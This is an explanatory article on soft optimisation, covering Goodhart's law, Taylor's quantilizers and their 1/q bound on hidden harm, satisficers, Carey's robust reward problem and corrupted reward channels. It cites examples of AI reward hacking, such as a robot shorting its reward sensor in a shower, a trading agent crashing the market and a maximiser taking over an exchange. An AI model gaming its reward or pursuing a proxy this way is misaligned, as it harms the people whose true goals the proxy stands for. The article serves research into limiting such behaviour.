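# Soft optimisation against a fixed distribution over utility functions

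## Imperfect objectives and the idea of limiting optimisation

Soft optimisation, or mild optimisation, covers any method that deliberately limits how strongly an AI system selects for a high score on its objective. Such a limit is wanted because objectives are nearly always imperfect. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the system an approximation, and a system that searches hard for the best score on an approximation tends to find the places where it is wrong. In some proposals, the designers also fix the system's uncertainty about human values before deployment, and later observations do not change it. The better-known alternative is value learning, in which an AI uses people's behaviour or feedback to infer what they want and usually keeps revising its estimate.

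### A trading agent

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent whose job is to make money on the stock market. The agent maximises its winnings and is indifferent to whether it crashes the market. The example comes from the abstract of a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper*.

A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation it could meet. "Buy an index fund and hold it" is a policy, and so is "bet on a fall in prices, then cause one". A *utility function* assigns every outcome, or every policy, a number for how good it is. The *true utility* captures everything the agent's owners want, including profit, a working market, staying out of prison and many other things that nobody thought to mention. The agent cannot observe the true utility directly. It has a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in, which here is profit in dollars.

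For most ordinary trading the two agree well enough. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper by Sven Neth forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, gives a small example of how they stop agreeing. It builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which the world is a list of features, all good to have, and the proxy includes only some of them. Neth's example has two features, x and y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Neth calls the features happiness and beauty, but x can also stand for the owners' profit and y for the health of the market.

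The best state within the budget has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. An agent starts at x = 3, y = 3, where true utility is 6, and maximises x alone. The budget has some slack at first, so the agent can raise x to about 3.58 without changing y, which lifts true utility to 6.58. After that, it can raise profit, x, only by reducing market health, y. When x reaches 4, y has dropped to 2 and true utility is back at 6. Raising x by the last quarter-unit, to about 4.25, takes y from 2 to zero and lowers true utility to 4.25.

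Maximising a proxy can sometimes leave things better than before. If the same agent starts at x = 2, y = 2, it begins with a true utility of 4 and finishes with 4.25. Neth therefore identifies a condition, Actual Balance, under which harm does follow. It holds when some feature that the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and any attainable world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already proved that if the process settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every ignored feature is at its lowest possible value there. Under Actual Balance, that state must be worse than today's, so harm is certain in the long run. The model does not specify how long this takes, and Neth is explicit that proxies can improve matters for a while.

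### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy is true utility plus random error, choosing the option with the highest proxy score also selects for positive error, so that option's true utility tends to be lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Taller players do tend to be better, but the team will play worse than the coach expected from its height.

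*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation leads to unusual states where the relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to its design limit but read too low beyond it. Similarly, a trading model trained on data from calm years is unreliable for the enormous, heavily leveraged positions that it scores highest.

In the *causal* form, the agent acts on something that was correlated with the target but does not cause it. For example, people carry umbrellas when rain is likely, but carrying one does not bring rain. Similarly, a fund that bids up thinly traded shares it already owns will report a higher value without having earned anything.

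*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone with different goals to exploit the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. The trading agent's equivalent is a company that learns which accounting ratios the agent screens for and manipulates its books to match.

More optimisation tends to worsen all four forms of Goodhart's law. Selection pressure alone, meaning choosing among options by their proxy score, can produce only the regressional and extremal forms. The causal form needs an agent that intervenes in the world, and the adversarial form needs other agents.

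How much worse the regressional form gets depends on the shape of the error. Suppose true utility and error both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread. Then the expected true utility of a policy is half its proxy score. It still rises with the score, so selecting harder still helps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find only a very weak Goodhart's law when the error is normal. The result changes when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, proxy and goal are *negatively* correlated among the top proxy scores, so a higher score in that range is evidence of a worse policy.

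A group at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, found something similar by numerical integration in the *AISC team report* (2023). In most of the cases they computed, expected true utility kept rising with the proxy score. It stopped rising only when the error's tail was heavier than true utility's and at least as heavy as that of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. In another example, the typical size of the error varied randomly between actions. Modest proxy scores then had higher expected true utility than very high ones, for which it fell back towards the average.

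An agent that knew the distribution of its errors could discount its scores accordingly, using a Bayesian estimate. Demski and Garrabrant presented this as a way to beat regressional Goodhart, provided the agent can compute the estimate and its prior is trustworthy. Demski has since withdrawn the claim, writing in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that Bayesian reasoning does not fully beat even regressional Goodhart.

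The extremal form is worse in practice because there is so little warning. The proxy may look sound under weak optimisation, but somewhat stronger optimisation can reach a region where it fails. Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rule of thumb and without measurements, that the forms appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They also point out that the adversary need not come from outside, since a search over a rich enough space of possibilities will include some that carry out adversarial strategies.

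Experiments have so far been better able to detect the early forms than the late ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a policy is optimised to score well on a learned reward model, a network that stands in for a judge of quality. They describe a reward model that treats length as a sign of quality because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better. They did not expect their results to capture adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the reward model, and they warned that the trends they measured might break down once models could.

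### Two separate choices

A designer who accepts that the proxy will be imperfect still has to make two decisions, which discussions of the subject often treat as one.

An agent can have a *utility distribution*, φ, which assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions, rather than committing to a single proxy. For example, a trading agent might assign 70 per cent to a function in which only profit matters and 30 per cent to one in which profit matters but a crash would be a disaster. A single proxy is the special case in which one function gets all the probability. After deployment, the agent can either learn by updating φ on new evidence or keep φ fixed.

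Letting the distribution φ change allows the agent to correct early mistakes, but its idea of what is good then depends on feedback it can influence. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing except the drug. An agent that learns its goals from people could have a reason to hand it out, since people on the drug are easy to satisfy. A fixed φ removes that incentive to steer the learning, but it keeps any initial errors. Sometimes the designer has little choice but to fix φ. The *AISC team report* notes that there may be no reliable way to update beliefs about values after deployment, in which case the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the prior beliefs its designers gave it.

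The other decision is how hard to optimise. A hard optimiser takes the policy with the highest score, or the highest average score under φ. A soft optimiser deliberately stops short of that maximum. The standard example is Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks actions from a *base distribution* γ by their proxy score and picks at random from the top few per cent. The base distribution could be a model of how humans act.

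The proposal that most directly combines a fixed φ with soft optimisation is Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). Gillen observes that an agent with complete trust in φ would take the policy with the highest expected value. The agent should not have that trust, because the top-ranked policy is the one where optimisation has found the largest upward error. He would have the designers measure how reliable φ is on normal policies and use that measurement to cap the strength of optimisation. φ has no mechanism for changing during deployment, as Gillen confirmed in an exchange with the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner. Gillen has since written on his author page that most of his work from before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is, so the proposal is better read as an argument than as his present forecast.

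Each decision can go either way whatever the other one is, which gives four kinds of agent.

| | Hard optimisation | Soft optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| **φ fixed after deployment** | The stock-market agent in the MIRI announcement: it maximises winnings, whatever happens to the market | The agent in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*: φ never changes, and its measured reliability caps the optimisation |
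| **φ updated after deployment** | An agent that Demski and Garrabrant discuss: it keeps improving its estimate of the right utility function and maximises the estimate | "Chill optimization" in Neth: maximise a proxy, stop when things get worse, build a better proxy, repeat |

Neth's scheme fits the bottom-right cell a little loosely, because the agent optimises fully within each round and is soft only in that it stops early. People may also do the updating, by switching the system off and constructing a new proxy. Neth thinks the scheme is plausible for public policy and for AI, but it needs somebody who can tell whether true utility is rising or falling, which is hard when damage arrives late or has several causes. The system must also let people switch it off.

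### Does the destination matter?

Much of the theory of value learning is about the updated, hard-optimising agent after it has finished learning. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes the idealised version, in which an AI learns from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, then maximises it so that it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah assumes the learner has as much data and computing power as it could use. The data include a human's reactions in arbitrary simulated environments, with fake memories of the life that led there.

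Those assumptions isolate the question of whether behaviour could reveal a correct utility function at all. They also set aside several practical problems that Shah lists, including the possibility that an agent might use its utility function to choose actions before the learning has converged. An agent with a frozen φ always acts on an unfinished estimate, and soft optimisation is supposed to make this tolerable.

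If the distribution is frozen and optimisation is limited, it arguably doesn't matter what value learning would converge to. The agent never gets close to unlimited feedback, so a proof that unlimited feedback leads to a good or bad outcome doesn't describe this agent. Gillen also intends the agent for a modest job, helping with alignment research on bounded tasks, and for that it may be enough that φ is uncertain about everything far from its training data.

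But Gillen suggests learning φ from labelled examples of humans performing tasks, and if that learning has a systematic bias, φ will contain the bias before it is frozen. The first frozen agent is also unlikely to be the last. If its designers retire it after a year, collect more feedback and deploy a successor with a better φ, they are doing value learning themselves in stages, and it matters again where that learning leads.

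## Quantilizers and the bound on hidden harm

A quantilizer limits optimisation by tying the agent to a distribution of ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor presented the idea at an ethics workshop of AAAI-16, a large AI conference, in a paper called *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The designers supply a base distribution γ over actions, a proxy that scores each action, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then does the following:

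1. It ranks the actions by proxy score, best first. If an action's outcome is uncertain, its score is its expected score.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that γ gives to the actions, and stops when the total reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, the agent counts only the part of its probability that fits.
3. It divides the counted probabilities by q, so that they sum to one, and draws an action at random from the result.

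Suppose γ is a model of human traders. It gives 4 per cent probability to a large bet on one company, 16 per cent to a portfolio of growth stocks, 50 per cent to an index fund and 30 per cent to a savings account, listed from highest to lowest expected profit. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps only the top 10 per cent of this probability, which is all 4 points of the large bet and 6 of the 16 points of growth stocks. Dividing by 0.1 gives a 40 per cent chance of the large bet and a 60 per cent chance of growth stocks, so the agent never chooses the index fund or the savings account.

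At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates γ. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under γ. An agent that can't list every action can approximate the procedure by sampling. For q = 0.01 it could draw 1,000 actions from γ, score them, keep the best ten and pick one of those at random. This takes a lot of computation when q is tiny, because the agent discards most of the actions it samples.

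### The 1/q bound

Each action a may cause hidden harm c(a), which the proxy doesn't count. Assume for now that c(a) is never negative. The agent doesn't know c, and the designers needn't know it either.

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Steps 2 and 3 ensure that Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q, because the agent counts no more than γ(a) for any action and then divides by q. The *density ratio*, which is how many times likelier an action is under the agent than under the base distribution, therefore never exceeds 1/q. The bound on expected cost follows in one line:

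Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected hidden cost of acting according to γ. So a 10 per cent quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 1 per cent quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the bound would hold even if the proxy ranked the actions in the worst possible order. Nobody has to vet individual actions either. Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to a big heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, but someone who searches hard by a faulty standard may narrow the choice to the rotten one.

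For example, suppose 10,000 actions are equally likely under γ. One of them causes a disaster with 1,000 units of hidden harm, and the others cause no hidden harm. The expected harm under γ is 1,000/10,000 = 0.1. Suppose the disaster also has the highest proxy score, as crashing the market might for an agent that bets on falling prices. A 1 per cent quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 actions, so it causes the disaster with probability 1/100, and its expected harm is 10. A maximiser always causes the disaster, so its expected harm is 1,000.

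| q | Highest possible chance of the disaster | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 0.0001 (maximisation) | certain | 1,000 |

If the disaster ranks below the top 100, the 1 per cent quantilizer never causes it. The agent reaches the upper bound of 10 only when all the hidden cost lies in the slice it samples from.

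The bound scales with the expected cost under γ, though, which is a weakness. If the human traders caused the disaster once in a hundred decisions, the expected cost under γ would be 10 and the bound for a 1 per cent quantilizer would be 1,000, the full cost of the disaster, so it would give no protection. The bound also covers only a single decision, and an agent that quantilizes afresh at every step of a long plan can drift much further from γ.

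### Why no other rule does better

Many other rules also limit optimisation. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that no rule can have a higher expected proxy score than the q-quantilizer while keeping its expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function.

The proof starts with any rule S in the set and a cost function that is zero for every action except one, a. For this cost function, the requirement on S reduces to S(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Since a could be any action, S must obey this cap for every action. Under these caps, the average proxy score is highest when the best-scoring action gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the total reaches one, which is how a quantilizer assigns probability.

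The theorem assumes the designers know only that the cost is never negative and that its average under γ is small. It also assumes they want a guarantee for the worst case consistent with those facts. Each q then gives the highest proxy score possible for its guaranteed limit on cost. The choice of q depends on how large the designers think the proxy's errors are.

This worst-case standard is also why a quantilizer draws its action at random. Suppose the trading agent instead always took the 50th-best of its 10,000 actions. It would take with certainty an action that γ takes once in 10,000 times, so its density ratio would be 10,000, the same as a maximiser's. If that action is the disaster, the cost is 1,000. When actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under γ, so there is no bound on the cost of a deterministic choice.

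The problem extends to methods that appear to combine optimisation with imitation, such as maximising a weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that an agent using this method still chooses a single action, and that its hidden losses have no limit when actions are continuous.

### Satisficers and trimmed quantilizers

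A *satisficer* accepts any plan that scores above some threshold, such as any plan that earns at least a million dollars. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of this idea, but a plain satisficer lacks the 1/q bound because it may choose any acceptable plan. It may choose the profit-maximising plan, which also earns at least a million dollars, or it may build a maximiser to do the work.

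A quantilizer could also build a maximiser, but γ limits how often it does. If human traders would launch an unrestricted profit-maximising program in one decision out of a million, a 1 per cent quantilizer would do so in at most one out of 10,000. It has no special reason to delegate to a maximiser, because that is not a good way to sample from the top of γ.

Randomising the satisficer doesn't fix it unless it samples from γ. If it draws uniformly from all conceivable plans that make a million dollars, most of those plans could be frauds. If it instead samples from γ and rejects every plan below the threshold, it is a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of γ that clears the threshold. The designers then choose the threshold but not q, which determines the bound on expected hidden harm. If only one human plan in 100,000 makes a million dollars, the agent's expected hidden harm can be 100,000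 times the human level. The same problem arises with a rule that accepts any plan scoring within, say, 5 per cent of the highest attainable score.

Another natural modification, discarding the very top of the ranking, lowers the proxy score without reducing the worst-case harm under the theorem's assumptions. It is motivated by extremal Goodhart, which suggests that the highest scores are the most suspicious. Suppose the agent in the example with 10,000 actions skips the best 0.1 per cent (the top ten) and samples from the 1 per cent below them (the next 100). Its density ratio is still 100, and the disaster could just as well be among those 100 actions, so the worst-case harm is still 10.

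Those assumptions may be too pessimistic. Designers who know that hidden harm rises steeply with the proxy score have a reason to trim. If they know the full distributions of the proxy's error and of true utility, they can calculate the best percentile and take the action there, without randomising. But the tail of the error distribution matters as much here as it did in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Data are scarcest in the tail, and a small mistake about it can move the best percentile a long way. Trimming may well be sensible in practice, but justifying it requires knowledge about the particular proxy.

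### Is a quantilizer only a maximiser with fewer bits?

One objection to quantilizers is that they are equivalent to a powerful maximiser with restricted output. Restricting output is an old proposal for containing such a maximiser, and few AI safety researchers are satisfied with it, so by this argument they should not be satisfied with quantilizers either. Picking from the top fraction q of a distribution takes log2(1/q) bits of selection. For the top 1/1,024, that is about ten bits, or ten yes-or-no choices. According to the objection, a q-quantilizer performs about as well at any goal as a perfect maximiser that may only output a plan log2(1/q) bits long, give or take a constant.

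To show the equivalence in one direction, suppose γ favours plans with short descriptions, so that an n-bit plan has a probability of roughly 2^−n. Then either the best n-bit plan takes up about the top 2^−n of the distribution by itself, or better plans already fill that space. In both cases, a quantilizer with q = 2^−n does at least as well as that plan. Conversely, a maximiser can use its n bits to point to an entry in a long pseudo-random list of samples from γ. The first few multiples of 2^n entries almost certainly include one from the top 2^−n, so n bits plus a small constant are enough to identify it.

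Both halves compare only proxy scores and leave out hidden harm. A maximiser with seven bits of selection chooses among 128 plans. If the plans are short computer programs and one of them pursues profit without restriction, the maximiser will run that program every time. A quantilizer with q = 1/128 applies the same amount of selection, but it is safer because it selects from a γ modelled on human traders. It will pursue profit this way at most 128 times as often as human traders would. That may still be almost never, since an action such as taking over the exchange can be very rare among humans even though its description is short.

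The objection does succeed against a quantilizer whose γ is a generic distribution over programs. The 1/q bound still holds, but the hidden harm it multiplies could already be terrible. The objection also shows how little a quantilizer adds to its base distribution. A 1 per cent quantilizer contributes under seven bits of optimisation. If the designers need a plan that a human would come up with once in a million tries, q has to be about a millionth, and the bound then allows a million times the hidden harm a human would cause.

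The quantilizer's safety therefore depends almost entirely on γ, the trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from, and MIRI concedes that the method depends strongly on how designers specify the distribution. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair for the agent in Taylor's paper, which needs an accurate model of human action and a way to score the model's outputs.

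### When the hidden part can also be good

So far, the hidden part of true utility has only subtracted from the proxy. Carey asks what happens to the guarantee when the hidden part can also add to the proxy. In his *robust reward problem*, true utility is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent knows and which serves as the proxy, and an implicit reward, which the agent doesn't know. The agent also has human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control and game tasks, with mixed results.

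Without some restriction on the implicit reward, no agent could guarantee any level of true utility. Carey requires the demonstrations to be *k-adequate*, meaning that the average implicit reward under γ is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave things out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations show them. For example, a trading firm need not write down "don't crash the market" if the traders the agent studies hardly ever crash it. The best strategy has the highest guaranteed true utility over all implicit rewards that meet this condition, and it depends on the range of values those rewards can take.

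| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive | Quantilizing, for a suitable q | Quantilizer's average proxy score − k/q |
| Losses of at most c, unlimited benefits | Maximising or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy score − c, or average proxy score under γ − k |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitating | Average proxy score under γ − k |

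The first row is Taylor's setting. Imitation, which is the quantilizer with q = 1, can be the best choice in this setting. If proxy scores hardly differ between actions, a smaller q gains almost nothing and multiplies the possible loss.

Taylor's guarantee is fragile because it assumes that no action has a positive implicit reward. In this row, where k is 0.1, that assumption limits a 1 per cent quantilizer's hidden loss to 0.1/0.01 = 10. If implicit rewards can be as high as 1, the loss can reach 109 by Carey's extended theorem, because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can offset hidden harm. For example, if 99 per cent of human behaviour has an implicit reward of 1, the remaining 1 per cent can average −109 and the overall mean is still −0.1. The quantilizer might sample only from that 1 per cent.

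In the second row, an agent can't lose more than c through hidden effects, so if c is small enough, it does best to take the highest proxy score and accept the loss. Suppose the best action scores 20, human actions score 12 on average, and k is 0.1. If c is 5, maximising guarantees 15 and imitation 11.9. If c is 10, maximising guarantees 10 and imitation is better. A quantilizer can't guarantee more than the better of these two options, even for values of c in between. Carey proves this by treating any strategy as a mixture of imitation and something else, and finding a possible implicit reward under which the mixture gets no more than a weighted average of the two guarantees, which can't exceed the larger of them.

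If hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unbounded, any departure from imitation can be arbitrarily bad. An agent that differs from γ takes some action more often than humans do and another less often. If the first action carries a huge hidden harm and the second a huge hidden benefit, sized so that the human average stays at −k, the demonstrations look adequate but the agent's expected true utility can be arbitrarily low.

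Human traders occasionally stop trading to report a fault in the exchange's software. Reporting a fault earns nothing, so it ranks near the bottom by profit, and a quantilizer that samples from the top 1 per cent of actions never does it. If the exchange needs those reports to keep running, the agent does harm by omission, and a bound that covers only non-negative costs misses that harm.

Which row is realistic depends on the task. The first row may be a fair approximation for a narrow job with a clear end, where the important unstated requirements are things to avoid. The third seems closer for an agent with broad powers and long-lasting effects, since its ordinary actions can have large unforeseen consequences, good or bad. MIRI mentions that Taylor found a related weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Imitation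 keeps its guarantee in that case but offers no prospect of doing better than the people it copies.

### Corrupted rewards

A quantilizer doesn't have to start from human behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) replace trust in human demonstrations with an assumption about how common errors are. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, when the reward it observes can differ from the true reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

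If any pattern of corruption is possible, the agent can't learn its way out. Perhaps the shower's high reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is true, or perhaps it is the other way round, and the observations are the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most a small share r of the states is corrupt. They add three conditions that make the environment easy:

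- the agent can always get from any state to any other;
- it can stay in a state for as long as it likes;
- high true rewards are common. On a scale from 0 to 1, at least half of the states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on for every level.

Even then, an ordinary reinforcement learner can do almost as badly as possible, because it seeks the state with the highest observed reward, which may be the shower. More surprisingly, a Bayesian agent that accounts for the corruption and tries to maximise true reward can do almost as badly as possible too. It cannot determine which states are corrupt, so it ends up favouring a particular state that may be corrupt.

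The quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks uniformly at random from the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, goes to the one it picked and stays there. By the third condition, the share of states above the threshold is at least 1 − δ. At most a share r of all states is corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most r/(1 − δ). Otherwise the agent gets a true reward of at least δ at every step, and its average is at least

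δ(1 − r/(1 − δ)).

A higher threshold raises the reward from a good pick but leaves fewer good states to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √r, which gives an average true reward of at least (1 − √r)². *Regret* is the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knows everything from the start. Its long-run value per step is at most 1 − (1 − √r)². With 0.1 per cent of states corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and regret is at most about 0.06. The bound weakens quickly, to 0.19 when 1 per cent of states are corrupt and about 0.53 at 10 per cent.

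Randomness helps here for the same reason as in Taylor's theorem. Corrupt states aren't scattered at random, because an agent that seeks high readings goes to the places where the readings are false. If corrupt states were scattered at random, picking at random among the good-looking states would add no benefit. Everitt and colleagues compare this random picking to the way programmers often shuffle the input to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs.

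How well randomising works also depends on whether the agent randomises over actions or states. Reinforcement learners commonly randomise their individual actions, for instance by occasionally taking one at random. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A learner that randomises over actions spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while the quantilising agent randomises over the two states and picks the good one half the time.

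The assumptions are demanding. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, outside toy problems, an agent usually can't stay wherever it likes and keep collecting reward. Their general version drops this condition and samples policies instead. It can't sample from all high-scoring policies, because a thousand routes to the same shower would count as a thousand good policies. The agent has to choose policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. To do this, it must estimate the value of every policy that picks its action from the current state alone, and work out which states each one's reward comes from. Everitt and colleagues offer this version for theoretical purposes only and leave a practical approximation to future work.

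## Why an agent would not simply maximise its average over possible values

An agent with a distribution φ over utility functions can score each action by its expected utility under φ, which is the average over the possible utility functions weighted by their probabilities, and take the action with the highest score. If φ is correct, no other rule, including quantilizing, gets more true utility on average. The case for soft optimisation therefore has to start from the ways in which φ can be wrong.

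### When the distribution is correct

Write V(a) for the true utility of action a and U(a) for its proxy score. Suppose the proxy is unbiased, so that for any action named in advance its errors average out to zero. Maximising the proxy still leads to disappointment. Let a* be the action with the highest proxy score and b the action that is truly best. Averaging over the possible errors (written E) gives

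E[U(a*)] ≥ E[U(b)] = V(b) ≥ E[V(a*)]

The first step holds because a* has the highest score, whatever the errors are. The equality holds because b doesn't depend on the errors, and the last step holds because no action has higher true utility than b. So on average the chosen action's score is at least as high as its true utility, and normally higher.

A Bayesian agent corrects for this. It uses φ to compute f(a), the expected true utility of action a given all the proxy scores, and takes the action B with the highest f. The scores alone determine B. Averaging f(B) over all the scores the agent might have seen therefore gives the average of V(B):

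E[f(B)] = E[V(B)]

The estimate is now unbiased even at the chosen action. The same equation holds for any other rule that chooses based on the scores, random or not, but B is optimal because no rule can pick an action with a higher f.

Suppose a trading strategy is truly worth 0 or 2, and a test on past prices is off by 1 in either direction, with equal probability in each case. A score of 3 means the strategy is worth 2, a score of −1 means it is worth 0, and a score of 1 leaves both possible, so the Bayesian estimate is 1. If the agent tests two strategies and takes the one with the better score, the winning score averages 1.75, but the winner's true worth averages only 1.375, as does its Bayesian estimate. Choosing by score and choosing by Bayesian estimate give the same strategy here. They can give different strategies when some tests are more reliable than others, because the Bayesian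 agent may prefer a modest score from a reliable test to a higher score from an unreliable one.

### Averaging leaves a single utility function

The expected utility of an action a under φ is Σ pᵢuᵢ(a), where pᵢ is the probability of utility function uᵢ. Because φ is fixed, this sum is itself a utility function, the mean of φ. An agent that maximises the average therefore maximises a single proxy.

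The trading agent from earlier gave 70 per cent probability to a function in which only profit matters and 30 per cent to one in which a crash would also be a disaster. If the disaster costs D, the mean utility is profit, minus 0.3D if the market crashes. The agent will crash the market whenever that brings in more than 0.3D of extra profit. An agent that was certain a crash costs exactly 0.3D would behave identically in every situation. (An agent that expects to learn more about values is different, because it has a reason to keep its options open in the meantime.)

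Maximising the average over possible values isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a robot can stand on a left or a right square. It gives 50.1 per cent probability to a utility function that counts turns spent on the left and 49.9 per cent to one that counts turns spent on the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever. If the distribution φ is right, no other policy has a higher expected value, even though this one looks like reckless pursuit of a barely favoured proxy.

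People who find the robot's behaviour alarming probably know something that φ leaves out, for example that values tend to have diminishing returns. Suppose each utility function instead grows with the square root of the share of time the robot spends on the square it rewards. Ignoring travel time, the robot now does best by spending about 50.2 per cent of its time on the left square. So the Bayesian answer to Goodhart's law is to put such knowledge into φ and then maximise.

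*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* gives reasons to doubt that maximising the average is enough. Demski first argues that a weighted mixture of somewhat wrong utility functions is itself a somewhat wrong utility function. The mixture may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation before it fails, but that is a difference of degree. Mixing encourages the agent to hedge, but only weakly, because the agent will still accept a terrible result on one function in exchange for moderate gains on many others.

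Including the true utility function in φ doesn't guarantee that the chosen plan will score above 0 on it either. Its weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the alternatives. Suppose every candidate function ranges from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight 0.4. A plan that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others has a mean of 0.6, which beats the mean of 0.4 for a plan that scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the others. Demski concludes that in the worst case the weight has to exceed one half. With a weight of 0.6, the chosen plan has a mean of at least 0.6, because a plan that scores 1 on the true function already achieves that. The other functions can contribute at most 0.4 of this mean, so the true function must contribute at least 0.2, which means the chosen plan scores at least 1/3 on it.

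The worst case is probably too pessimistic, as Demski accepts. Candidate utility functions that fit the same evidence about people should overlap, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while scoring very badly on one. Someone replying to the post also objects that the threshold of one half depends on true utility being roughly linear in resources. If losing some key ingredient causes a steep loss, and φ reflects this, the agent has a strong reason to preserve that ingredient. But both points are further assumptions about φ that would need to be justified.

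In the same discussion, Demski mentions replacing the average with a weighted product, in which the agent raises each utility to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A zero on any candidate function makes the product zero, so the agent never chooses a plan that gives any candidate zero utility. But this means that a zero on a far-fetched candidate with a tiny weight can rule out a plan.

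Neth reaches a similar conclusion about decision theory in general. An agent whose preferences obey the standard axioms maximises some utility function, but the axioms do not restrict what the agent values.

### When the distribution is wrong

The optimality proof assumed the ideal φ, which correctly incorporates everything the designers know. A real agent has only an estimate φ′, because good priors are hard to specify and exact Bayesian calculation usually requires too much computation. It therefore maximises f′, its estimate of the ideal expectation f. Since f′ is a proxy for f, just as U was a proxy for V, the inequality at the start of this section applies again, and the agent tends to select actions for which f′ is higher than f.

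If the agent represents this uncertainty too, with a probability distribution over the possible versions of φ, it has to estimate that distribution and maximise an average under it, which is a third proxy. An average of averages is also an average with different weights, so with everything fixed, the extra layer again leaves one mean utility function. The new weights may be better than the old ones, in which case φ′ wasn't the best use of what the agent knew.

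The damage can be large even when φ′ is inaccurate for only a few actions. Suppose the true utilities of 1,000 actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of the proxy's error is 0.1 for 990 "safe" actions and 10 for the other ten, "unsafe" ones. The best safe score will be around 3.2, and nearly all of that is true utility. The best unsafe score will be around 15, but its expected true utility is only about 0.15, because the error variance is 100 times the variance of true utility.

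An agent with the ideal φ knows this and takes the safe action. Now suppose the agent instead has φ′, which puts the error on unsafe actions at 1 instead of 10. The agent halves the unsafe score, gets an estimate of about 7.7, and takes the unsafe action, whose true utility is about 0.15. The agent was right about 99 per cent of the actions, but because it maximised, it chose one from the remaining 1 per cent.

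Experience could correct some of these errors. A *calibrated* learner adjusts its estimates until they match the average results. If actions it rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it lowers their ratings, and its highest-rated actions are then those at about 0.989. Demski thinks calibration handles regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian updating does, because a Bayesian agent can keep making a systematic error if none of its hypotheses is exactly true. Calibration doesn't help much with extremal Goodhart, since the learner has seen few extreme cases. And if φ is frozen, the designers have to finish calibrating it before deployment, using the cases they have by then.

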